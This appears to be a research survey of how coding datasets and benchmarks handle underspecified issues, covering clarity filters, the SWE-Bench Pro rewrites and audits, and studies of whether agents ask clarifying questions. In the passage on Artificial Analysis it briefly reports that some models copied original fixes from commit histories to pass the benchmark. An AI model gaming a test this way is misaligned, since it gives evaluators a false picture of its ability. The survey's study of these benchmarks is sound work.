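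On 110 SWE-bench issues, SPICE matched the majority of OpenAI's annotators 87.3% of the time. This accuracy alone doesn't show that SPICE can find unclear issues, because most issues are clear by majority vote. The 590 issues that split the annotators and the alpha of 0.21 to 0.24 imply that a majority flagged roughly 12 to 14% of the 1,699 as unclear, so a program that called every issue clear would be right 86 to 88% of the time. That baseline may differ for the 110 issues, which came in nearly equal numbers from each project. The group also had people review 48 of the labels. The reviewers agreed with 93.5% of the clarity ratings, but they saw SPICE's verdict and reasoning first, which probably raised their agreement.

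*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, from a Zhejiang group, introduces a different tool, ExLabel, which learns from rated issues one at a time. For each issue, a language model predicts the rating, compares it with the human rating, and writes a note about what it understood or got wrong. ExLabel stores these notes and can revise or delete earlier ones. To rate a new issue, it retrieves the three notes that seem most useful and gives them to the model.

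The Zhejiang group tested these methods on 300 issues that it had held back, on which OpenAI's annotators had been unanimous. They had called 18 underspecified and 282 clear. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, the published scores work out to these counts:

| Method | Underspecified issues found (of 18) | Clear issues wrongly flagged (of 282) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 16 |
| Codex, which can explore the code | 10 | 10 |
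| SPICE | 18 | 81 |
| ExLabel | 11 | 7 |

SPICE finds the 18 issues that all three developers considered too vague, but it would also discard more than a quarter of the good tasks. ExLabel discards very few good tasks but misses 7 of the 18 vague issues. Those 18 are the easy cases, because the test excludes every issue on which the developers disagreed.

ExLabel does worse outside Python. On 573 issues in seven other languages, it found 9 of the 26 underspecified ones and wrongly flagged 32 clear ones. SWE-rebench V2 may have the same problem, because Nebius checked its filter only against Python issues, which make up about a fifth of the collection.

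Tools that look for slightly different faults disagree even more. *PAIChecker* (2026), which checks whether a pull request matches its issue, compared its results with SPICE's on 644 tasks. SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. If the tools had flagged tasks independently at those rates, about 62 would have overlapped. Some disagreement is legitimate, since a clear issue can have a pull request that does something else. But a curator would end up with a noticeably different dataset depending on which tool they used.

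### What other training sets do with unclear text

The first SWE-rebench labels its issues for clarity but doesn't remove the unclear ones. Badertdinov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-72B on OpenAI's annotations to predict whether each issue was clear, and attached the predictions as labels so that users could filter for themselves. The labels are weak. On 413 test examples, the model found about 17 of the 84 unclear ones. It was right 79% of the time, while calling every issue clear would have scored 80%. Before fine-tuning, the same model found slightly more of the unclear issues, with a recall of 0.26 instead of 0.20.

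This policy keeps some vague issues in the dataset, including the example task in Badertdinov and colleagues' paper. A user of typedflow, a small Python project, reports that "the new syntax doesn't work", that it doesn't accept arguments correctly, and that something is wrong with the life of cache tables. The model gave this issue a 3, the worst score for clarity. The hidden test sets up a small pipeline with the new syntax and checks that one table's life equals 1. An agent could find the fault by reading the code, but the report doesn't include the correct value.

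Anyone who trains on SWE-rebench therefore decides whether to use the labels. Golubev and colleagues, from the same Nebius team, filtered out unclear issues for the training run described in the first section. Nebius's public leaderboard, which tests models on 294 tasks from the collection, limits issue length and difficulty but not clarity score. Its prompt for every model includes the line "Do not ask any questions to the environment" and correctly explains that the environment is an automated system that can only execute commands. A model given a vague issue has therefore been instructed to proceed without asking for clarification. This prompt is for testing, though, and does not by itself affect training.

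SWE-Gym is an older and smaller set. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes 2,438 runnable tasks from 11 Python projects, modelled closely on SWE-bench, and a raw collection of 64,689 issues without runnable environments. Oliva and colleagues, who call SWE-Gym unlabelled, took their 840 tasks from it and later ran SPICE on 6,802 of its issues. SPICE rated 58.5% of these well-specified and the rest, about two in five, unclear. The issues came from 291 projects, so most must belong to the raw collection. The share rated unclear may be too high, because SPICE flagged many clear issues in the Zhejiang test. But it flagged only 9 of 250 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that unscreened issues really are much vaguer. SWE-Gym later supplied the tasks for an agent that trained with a simulated user.

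A third approach is to generate the issue text. SWE-smith starts with working code and automatically introduces a bug that makes tests fail. No user reported the bug, so the pipeline has to produce the description too. SWE-rebench V2 also uses generated descriptions. Alongside the filtered set, Nebius released more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests that have no linked issue. A language model reads each pull request's description and code change, then writes a problem statement with a list of expected behaviours.

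The prompt for this model includes the instruction "If intent is unclear, state a brief assumption." The model has seen the fix, so its assumption will usually be right. Where a real report would have left a gap, the agent gets a statement that already fills it. This removes occasions for asking more thoroughly than a filter does, because no trace of the gap remains. The generated statements can also give too much away. When the researchers generated statements for 509 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a language model found that 23% revealed implementation details beyond those in the reference text, and 2.4% revealed the solution itself.

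One reason SWE-rebench V2 gives for collecting real issue reports is that synthetic tasks may lack their noise and ambiguity. This is a fair point, but it is in tension with using a filter meant to remove ambiguity.

These public datasets only partly support the claim that underspecified issues are removed from coding datasets. SWE-rebench V2 filters by default, the original SWE-rebench leaves filtering to its users, and SWE-Gym was released without clarity labels. We can't infer from these datasets what companies that sell coding agents do with their private training tasks.

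### Comparing filtered with unfiltered training

The V2 paper includes no training experiments. Its researchers say that a convincing run across many languages would need substantial extra infrastructure. They call direct comparisons of filtered and unfiltered training "important future work".

The Zhejiang group has since made a smaller comparison. It took 5,000 random tasks from the first SWE-rebench and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt them. It then used each labelling method to drop tasks with unclear issues or poor tests, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, to imitate the successful attempts at the tasks that remained. The last column shows how the trained models did on SWE-bench Verified:

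| Filter | Tasks dropped (of 5,000) | Successful attempts left | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| Plain prompt | 2,140 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| SPICE | 4,124 | 582 | 57.6% |
| ExLabel | 3,276 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

Filtering with ExLabel raised the resolve rate by nearly 12 percentage points with less than half the training examples, but a crude filter made results worse. The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from clearer issues, because each filter removed both tasks with unclear text and tasks with bad tests. Some of the gain may also come from the filtered tasks resembling the test set, SWE-bench Verified. About a third of the rated issues that ExLabel learned from come from SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Verified consists of issues that passed those same ratings.

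The result has little bearing on whether agents ask questions. Neither the training nor the test included anyone who could answer, and the researchers counted only resolved issues. If anything, filtering arguably reduces guessing in this kind of training. The small model imitates only attempts that passed the hidden tests, and on an ambiguous issue those are mostly lucky guesses, so an unfiltered set would give it more guesses to copy.

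## SWE-bench Pro: adding missing details instead of dropping the task

A clarity filter discards a task if its text is unclear, even when the code change behind it would test an agent well. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations for AI developers, kept such changes and had people write better requests for them. Its web page for *SWE-Bench Pro* says that benchmarks often remove ambiguous issues, which "doesn't reflect a real developer's workflow". But agents don't face ambiguous issues in SWE-Bench Pro either, because people resolve the ambiguity before the agent starts.

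### How people rewrite a task

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. Anyone can download 731 of them, which come from 11 open-source projects. Scale AI keeps the other tasks private, including 276 from code that it bought from startups.

Each task starts from two consecutive commits (saved versions of a project's code), where the second fixes a bug or adds a feature. Commit messages are often terse or missing, so a task may begin with no usable request at all. People gather what they can from the commit, the pull request and any issue discussion, then write a description with up to three parts:

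- The problem statement describes what is wrong or wanted, in the style of a GitHub issue.
- The requirements list what the solution must do. The writers base them on the hidden tests, so if a test checks for a particular error message, a requirement gives the message.
- The interface gives the name, location, inputs and outputs of new or changed functions that the tests may call. Writers add it only when a change needs it.

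The *SWE-Bench Pro* paper shows one commit before and after rewriting. The original message was "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no description. (vCard is a file format for address-book entries.) The rewritten issue answers most of what a developer would want to know:

| What a developer might ask | Answer in the rewritten issue |
|---|---|
| What happens now? | The import fails or creates an empty contact. |
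| How can I reproduce it? | Export a contact as vCard 4.0, for example from an iPhone, and import the file. |
| Which fields have to work? | The standard ones that already work for versions 2.1 and 3.0, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. |
| What about fields the program doesn't know? | Ignore them and carry on with the import. |

Requirements go into more detail. In another task, the agent has to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, use Google Books when Amazon has no data on a book. Under the eight requirements, the code must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match, and try Google only if the request sets two particular options. The interface specifies a function named `fetch_google_book` that returns the data if the request succeeds and `None` otherwise.

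Someone at Open Library could have told the agent what to do when there were two matches. The name `fetch_google_book` matters only because the tests may call it, so a person who just wanted the feature wouldn't care about it.

### What the additions keep and what they remove

Rewriting the task descriptions lets Scale AI use harder and more varied changes. The original fixes average 107 changed lines across about four files, and all of them change at least 10 lines. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. SWE-Bench Pro also includes many tasks that add new features. A filter applied to the original text would probably have discarded the vCard task, which had only a one-line message with little detail.

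The drawback of adding details is that agents have little reason to ask anything. Scale AI acknowledges that its benchmark measures how well models implement a change given "significant details", not their "ability to resolve ambiguity". It also notes that real tasks can be underspecified and that a version without the requirements might be interesting.

It ran a small version of that experiment by giving two models only the problem statements:

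| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their successes, although the paper says that agents should be able to solve the tasks from the problem statement alone. Scale AI attributes the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different function names or designs. Asking an ordinary user would recover only some of GPT-5's 17.5-point drop, so the drop overstates the value of an answer, *q* − *p*.

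Researchers could still use the requirements to study whether agents ask for missing details, because the requirements already contain the answers. A researcher could give them to a simulated user and give the agent only the vague request. LHAW, a later benchmark, does something similar by taking details back out of such tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro is a test set, but SWE-rebench V2 has generated problem statements that give its training tasks much the same form. An agent trained only on such descriptions would get plenty of practice following long specifications and almost none noticing that an important line is missing.

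### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February. By the time OpenAI audited the benchmark, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter checked the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, agents built on Codex, its coding agent, explored each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

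The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only suspicious tasks and could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. The first two are what its February audit called narrow and wide tests. Low-coverage tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass, and misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

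In one Open Library task, the description asks for one space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The contradiction is small, and an agent would have no reason to ask about it because the description looks clear.

Low-coverage tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers, which leaves 23 to 25% for the other three categories. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a blog post from a company that sells its own way of grading agents, lists overly strict tests as the most common fault. If that is right and each task counts under one category, underspecified prompts make up at most half of that 23 to 25%, or about 12% of the benchmark (90 tasks).

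OpenAI also has a stake in the result, because its models compete on this benchmark. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from the index in June because some models copied the original fixes from the projects' commit histories. Codex's overall score then rose from 65 to 76.

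### What Scale AI found when it checked

Scale AI published a repaired version in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a paper by Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, report that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. They count each task once, under its main fault:

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
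| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is 480 tasks, or 66%, but about half of these had problems with the grading setup that are unrelated to how clear the request is. In 156 tasks, or 21%, the description omitted or contradicted something that the tests check. That is close to the 23 to 25% that OpenAI's figures leave for strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts together. The two teams sorted faults differently, and Dan and colleagues knew of OpenAI's audit, so the match may be partly luck. Some of the 119 repairs may have added details that most agents already got right. Still, the benchmark's makers now accept that about a fifth of the descriptions didn't match their tests.

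Another group's repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu report that 75 of these had overly narrow tests. The group drew its list of faulty tasks partly from OpenAI's audit, so the repair isn't an independent check on OpenAI.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. It may have memorized some of the solutions, since the original fixes were public before these models existed. But if an agent succeeds 99.4% of the time without asking questions, even perfect answers could add only 0.6 percentage points, so asking would almost never be worthwhile.

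### Why careful rewriting still leaves gaps

One of the repaired tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security vulnerabilities. The task is to list the applications installed on a Mac. In the hidden test, the program can't read the name of an application stored at `/System/Applications/Sample.app`, and the only accepted answer is "Sample". According to the original description, agents should keep names exactly as the system returned them, apart from trimming whitespace, so two of the agents Dan and colleagues tried reported "Sample.app" and failed. No agent solved the task with that description, but all five they tested solved it after the description was repaired to include removing ".app".

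The original developer probably thought about that ending for a few seconds, if at all. Writing a feature involves many such decisions, and the tests depend on some of them. A curator has to work backwards from the finished code to find every decision that the tests depend on but the description doesn't settle.

Complete descriptions are harder to write for large changes. Suppose the tests depend on *n* decisions and the curator overlooks each with probability *ε*, independently of the others. The description is then complete with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. In an invented example where *ε* is 2%, a small fix with 5 decisions gets a complete description 90% of the time, and a feature with 20 decisions gets one 67% of the time. So a benchmark made up of long changes will have more gaps even if its writers are very careful. A gap doesn't always make an agent fail, because the agent may happen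 to make the same choice as the developer.

Like OpenAI's annotators, the people who wrote the descriptions had seen the original fix, so "Sample" may have looked like the obvious name to them. Dan and colleagues therefore gave each edited description to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, and kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than asking someone who has read the fix whether the description seems clear, although one success doesn't prove that solutions based on other reasonable readings would pass.

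Dan and colleagues first had an agent compare the descriptions with the tests and original fixes, and flagged 161 tasks. They then found 39 more by examining strong agents' failed attempts. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also used strong agents' attempts to help find missing details.

Adding detail can make a description dictate the solution. Scale AI wrote in its 2025 paper that its requirements never leak solutions, but 22 tasks turned out to have this fault. In one, from the encrypted email service Tutanota, the description told the agent which block of error-handling code to change. The repaired description only specifies which error the rest of the program should receive. Dan and colleagues discarded a task if its test depended on how the original fix happened to be written, since stating that detail would have given the solution away.

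Missing names are easier to catch than missing behaviour. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) built a program that looks for names, file paths and exact values that the tests need but the description omits. It found such gaps in a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks whose descriptions are either release notes or summaries written by language models, but in almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to fit the tests. The program doesn't look for unstated behaviour in general, so a description with few detected gaps may still be incomplete.

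Curators can also leave a gap in the description and write tests that accept any reasonable way of filling it. DeepSWE, the benchmark that Artificial Analysis adopted in place of SWE-Bench Pro, partly does this. Its 113 tasks have short prompts, and each has many acceptable solutions, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *TestJack* describes one task, about a scrolling text display, whose prompt allows two readings of the display's initial state. The official tests check that state only with automatic scrolling on, when both readings give the same result, so every audited attempt passed. This is fair to the agent, but it also gives full credit to an agent that picks one reading without mentioning the other.

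## HumanEvalComm and ClarifyCoder: unclear requirements in single functions

To repair SWE-Bench Pro, engineers had to work backwards from finished code to find what each description had left out. Researchers avoid this work with short programming problems by taking a complete description and removing or changing one detail, so they know exactly which question would recover the original.

### How HumanEvalComm alters a problem

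Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, started with HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small Python exercises. Each exercise describes one function, usually with a few examples of its results, and has about eight tests. They altered the descriptions in three ways:

- Ambiguous: a statement can mean different things.
- Inconsistent: the examples contradict the text.
- Incomplete: part of the description is missing.

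One experienced engineer made the changes by hand and another reviewed them, which took about 130 hours. They produced 762 altered problems, including some that combine two changes.

HumanEvalComm reports that it was surprisingly hard to make a problem ambiguous. If "sort the array descendingly" becomes "sort the array", the examples in the problem still show the order, so there is no need to ask. The modified descriptions therefore often include a wrong alternative, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)".

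One exercise asks for a function called `incr_list`. The hidden tests always expect it to add 1 to each number:

| Version | What the text asks for | Result shown for [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Original | elements incremented by 1 | [2, 3, 4] |
| Ambiguous | elements incremented by a number | [2, 3, 4] |
| Inconsistent | elements incremented by 1 | [3, 4, 5] |
| Incomplete | elements incremented | none |
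| Ambiguous and inconsistent | elements incremented by a number | [3, 4, 5] |

With the incomplete version, a model that writes code straight away has to choose how much to add. Programmers usually take "increment" to mean "add 1", so the model will probably add 1 and pass. A model that asks gets the answer "1", writes the same code and also passes. In the notation of the first section, *p* is already close to *q*, so asking gains very little. Wu and Fard still count the model that didn't ask as having failed to communicate.

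Asking is more useful in the inconsistent version, because the text and the examples conflict and only the user can say which is right. A model passes if it follows the text but fails if it follows the examples. The last version is unfair because its text and examples agree, so a careful model would have no reason to ask, and it would add 2 and fail.

Wu and Fard treat asking about every altered problem as a perfect score. But on some of them, a sensible engineer wouldn't ask.

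### How often models asked

The prompt told each model that it could either write code or ask clarifying questions. The communication rate is the share of first responses that contain no code. Another model, GPT-3.5, saw both the original and the altered description, answered the questions and rated each response. It rated a response "good" if the questions would recover all the missing information, "fair" if they would recover only some, and "bad" if they were irrelevant or the response contained no questions. The good question rate is the share of all responses rated "good".

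| Model | Solved, original problems | Solved, altered problems | Communication rate | Good question rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 14.2% | 13.4% |
| CodeLlama | 29.9% | 19.4% | 10.2% | 37.6% |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 76.8% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 71.8% | 45.7% | 30.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12.8% | 26.3% | 37.9% | 58.7% |

Although the prompt offered them the choice, the models wrote code for between 62% and 95% of the altered problems. (DeepSeek Chat's low score on the original problems is mostly a formatting fault, because it often left out the markup that the grading program needed.)

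The last column is unreliable. CodeQwen1.5 Chat can't have asked good questions in 41.7% of its responses if only 4.8% of them contained no code. Wu and Fard found that GPT-3.5 sometimes rated code with an explanation as a good question. Six graduate students who checked a sample found that GPT-3.5 also supplied the missing information 33 to 41% of the time when one of the four open models hadn't asked anything, so those models' scores on the altered problems are probably too high. This happened less than 1% of the time when GPT-3.5 was the model being tested, so GPT-3.5's fall from 65.6% to 31.3% is the most trustworthy result in the table.

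GPT-3.5 asked about 32% of the incomplete problems but only 6% of the ambiguous ones and 6% of the inconsistent ones. Missing information may be easier to notice than conflicting statements. CodeQwen1.5 Chat asked about 1.3% of the incomplete problems. Wu and Fard suggest that training leads some code models to complete code even when requirements are missing.

All five models came out before OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, so their habit of guessing instead of asking can't have started with copying its filter. Other training data might still be responsible. Programming exercises almost always come with a complete description and call for code in reply, and models were trained on many of them before anyone trained agents on GitHub issues.

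### Making models ask more

Wu and Fard also built an agent, Okanagan, in which a model writes code, reviews the problem and its code, asks any questions it has, and then rewrites the code using the answers. With GPT-3.5, the communication rate rose from 14% to 73%, and the share of altered problems solved rose from 31.3% to 39.6%.

Okanagan solved only 27.5% of the original problems, which need no questions, while GPT-3.5 alone solved 65.6%. Wu and Fard explain that Okanagan often asked questions anyway, and they graded only the first response on these problems. If needless questions account for the whole drop, Okanagan asked about at least 38% of the clear problems. The grading exaggerates the harm, since a real user would reply that the description is complete and then get the code. But Okanagan hasn't taught the model to distinguish clear problems from unclear ones, because it raises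 the asking rate fivefold on unclear problems but also asks about many clear ones.

ClarifyCoder, a 2025 framework, changes the model itself instead of the program around it. Its developers argue that models should be able to recognise unclear requirements. They generated unclear versions of tasks from existing programming datasets and fine-tuned models to ask for clarification before writing any code. Unlike a clarity filter, this method deliberately adds unclear tasks to the training data.

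The training data also needs clear problems, with code as the right response, so that the model doesn't learn to ask every time. Ideally, it would include pairs of clear and unclear problems that differ in only one detail. The trained model must also be tested on ordinary coding problems to measure how many needless questions it asks. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate questions without feedback on how useful the answers are, whereas some later projects use reinforcement learning with a simulated user.

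### When the user speaks first

In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) measured how much models gain from a user's information when they don't have to ask for it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet shorten programming problems to one-sentence summaries. In one problem, two flight attendants serve lunch on a plane, and the model has to calculate when a given passenger eats. The summary leaves out the order in which the attendants serve the rows and seats.

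The tested model writes a solution from the summary. A simulated user, who has the full problem and a correct solution, then comments on the attempt, and the model tries again, up to five times. Pan and colleagues compared this with the full description and with a version in which the model criticises its own attempts and learns nothing new. The table gives the average share of tests that ten models passed:

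| Problem set | Full description | Summary, self-criticism | Summary, a paragraph from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 33.5% | 3.4% | 38.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.9% | 27.4% | 65.5% |
| ClassEval | 71.4% | 48.3% | 67.9% |

Thinking longer didn't make up for the missing facts, but the user's comments recovered most of the loss. On APPS they recovered more than was lost, probably because a user who knows the solution also helps with the programming. The gain therefore overstates how much an answer to a clarifying question would help.

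The models' ranking also changed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ranked first of the ten on LiveCodeBench with full descriptions (96.1%) but fourth with paragraph comments (74.7%), so the best model on complete specifications isn't necessarily the best at using a person's corrections.

In every run the user starts the exchange, so the study doesn't measure whether a model would have asked. The setup resembles the situation Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe, where acting first is reasonable because someone will correct a misinterpretation. The simulated user reads every attempt immediately and never gets tired. Even with that help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about three attempts on average to solve an APPS problem, and a human user would have had to review each one.

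### ClarEval and the number of turns

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, tested newer agents and also measured how efficiently they ask. They altered 750 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench in three ways, for a total of 2,250 tasks. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and three senior engineers checked it. An example of each alteration:

| What is unclear | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | Return the sum of all even numbers in a list. | Write a function to process a list of integers. |
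| Missing premises | Find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string. | Find a palindrome using the given string. |
| Ambiguous terminology | Sort a list of dictionaries by "id". | Organize a list of items based on "id". |

GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the clarified problems and 8.9% of the altered ones. This gap is much larger than GPT-3.5's in HumanEvalComm, partly because these alterations remove more of the requirements. For example, nobody could tell from "process a list of integers" that the user wants the sum of the even ones.

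For the dialogue tests, a script plays the user. If the agent's question matches a keyword, the script gives the missing detail, and otherwise it tells the agent to follow standard practice. Li and colleagues use these measures, among others:

- Key question coverage is the share of the user's main intentions that the agent's questions address.
- Missing premises recall is the share of missing technical details that the agent has recovered by the end of the dialogue.
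- Average turns to clarify is the average number of the turn in which the agent recovered each detail.

Suppose two details are missing, and an agent recovers one in its first turn and the other in its third. Its recall is 1, and it takes 2 turns on average to recover a detail. An agent that recovers one detail in the first turn and then gives up has a better average of 1 turn, but its recall is only 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore combine the two measures into one score, in which a detail counts for 1 if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The first agent scores 0.75 and the second 0.5.

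These are the results for six of the eleven agents:

| Agent | Key question coverage, first reply | Missing details recovered | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 0.867 | 0.951 | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.847 | 0.930 | 1.90 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.855 | 0.643 | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 0.833 | 0.396 | 1.58 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 0.817 | 0.385 | 1.60 |

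The agents' first replies are about equally good, but some agents recover far more of the missing details than others. GPT5-Coder tends to put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder asks one question, waits for the answer, and only then identifies other missing details.

The instructions told every agent to ask if a task was unclear and not to guess. The results therefore show how well agents ask when told to, but are weak evidence of whether they would ask unprompted. Every task is also unclear, so the only downside to asking each time is the extra turns. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check 200 questions from GPT5-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1, and in 111 of them the agent didn't ask for the missing information.

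Some of the scoring is as strict as Wu and Fard's. In the "organize" example, CodeLlama-70B sorted the items in ascending order without asking, which counts as a failure even though the original problem doesn't give an order either and ascending is the usual default.

### Do better coders ask better questions?

Li and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT5-Coder are excellent at coding but often lack the communication skills of a good partner. Their results don't support this, because GPT5-Coder has the best combined score (0.722, against 0.605 for Claude Opus 4.1 in second place). They also don't report coding scores for the eleven agents, so they can't show how coding and communication skills are related.

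They find that coverage of key questions is lower over a whole dialogue than in a single reply, and take this to mean that the two settings test different skills. For example, GPT5-Coder's coverage falls from 0.867 to 0.529. But a whole dialogue includes the first reply, so by their definition coverage shouldn't fall. The two settings may score questions differently.

Wu and Fard's table covers five models, which are too few to show whether better coders ask fewer questions. CodeQwen1.5 Chat was the best coder and asked questions least often, but DeepSeek Coder was nearly as good and asked six times as often.

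The comparison between Aider and Codex, two programs that run a model as a coding agent, is more informative. Both used GPT-5, but Codex recovered 75% of the missing details and Aider recovered 40%, so something in the surrounding program must account for much of the difference. An agent's failure to ask therefore isn't always due to the model's training data.

### What a single function can't show

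A function exercise has no project for the agent to search, so if the description leaves out a detail, asking immediately is the best move. In a real project, the agent might find the sort order in a neighbouring function or the expected date format in an existing test, so it should look there before asking. Wu and Fard had trouble making problems ambiguous, which shows how much even two or three examples can settle, and a repository contains far more evidence than that.

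An agent trained only on function exercises could therefore learn to ask too early. Its asking rate on those exercises would look excellent, but it might interrupt users with questions it could answer by reading the code. Testing for this requires a repository, as in the experiments of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, where agents get real issues with the details removed.

An answer to a clarifying question is also easier to use in a short exercise. Once a model knows that `incr_list` should add 1, it has almost finished. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole projects from vague requests, and the agents could ask a simulated user for the hidden requirements. Asking closed only part of the gap between these agents and agents that had the full requirements from the start, and agents that uncovered more of the requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests. Peng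 and colleagues found that the main difficulty was keeping track of the clarified requirements and turning them into a working project.

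## Ask or Assume, LHAW and AM-Bench: whether newer agents ask for missing details

For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o remove details from clear GitHub issues, and found that coding agents mostly didn't ask for them unless the prompt encouraged it. They first published this as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). Other researchers have since run similar experiments with newer models and longer tasks. Some of the newer agents ask often, but how often depends heavily on the prompt and the program that runs the model.

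### A second agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster, in *Ask or Assume?* (2026), split the work between two agents. The main agent explores the project and edits the code. An intent agent reads the record of the main agent's work so far and looks for information that the request should have included. This split is meant to catch assumptions that an agent busy with a fix may not notice it is making.

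They tested this on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, using OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents. Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, a blog post about a later revision of the paper, gives these resolve rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6:

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
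| Vague issue, no questions possible | 54.8% | – |
| Vague issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Vague issue, two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With two agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well on vague issues as on full ones. (A summary on the Hugging Face page for *Ask or Assume?* gives 70.8% for the full issues, which barely changes the comparison.) Every row used the same model, so the 8-point difference between one agent and two is due only to how the agents were arranged.

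Vaughan also reports how often the two-agent system asked. It asked about 68.8% of the tasks, with about three questions for each. The percentages fit a set of 500 tasks, which gives these counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | Tasks | Solved when it couldn't ask | Solved by the two-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent system asked | 344 | 153 (44%) | 227 (66%) |
| Two-agent system didn't ask | 156 | 121 (78%) | 120 (77%) |

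So the system asked mostly where guessing tended to fail. Every issue in the set is underspecified, so each one where it didn't ask counts as a missed question, for a rate of 31%. Many of those questions would have gained little, so the rate is not a good count of mistakes. The same pattern could also arise if the system asked about hard tasks whether or not the text was the problem. Ruling that out would require checking how often it asks about the full issues.

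Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the tasks, with 8.7 questions each. That is more than three times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, and the two models had the same resolve rate.

These results show that current models can find the gaps, but they are weak evidence of what an agent does on its own, because giving an agent the job of finding missing information effectively tells it that some may be missing. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that this design and plain prompting both often miss necessary questions, so the approach may also fail to find some gaps.

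### Removing details from longer tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a paper from Scale AI, went beyond bug fixes. They took clear tasks from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas (which tests how well agents use a range of online tools) and TheAgentCompany (which simulates office work at a software company). A language model picked out the separate pieces of information in each task and sorted them into four kinds:

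| Kind | What it covers | Example of a request that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? |
| Constraint | Rules and thresholds | "List top customers." By revenue or by number of orders? |
| Input | Where the data is | "Use the latest dataset." Which one? |
| Context | Background knowledge | "Send the report to the team." Which team? |

The model also scored each piece for criticality (how badly the task fails if the agent gets it wrong) and guessability (how easily the agent could work it out). Both scores are 0, 0.5 or 1, and the best candidates for removal have the highest value of

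priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The exact name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent can't find the right one anywhere in the project. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5.

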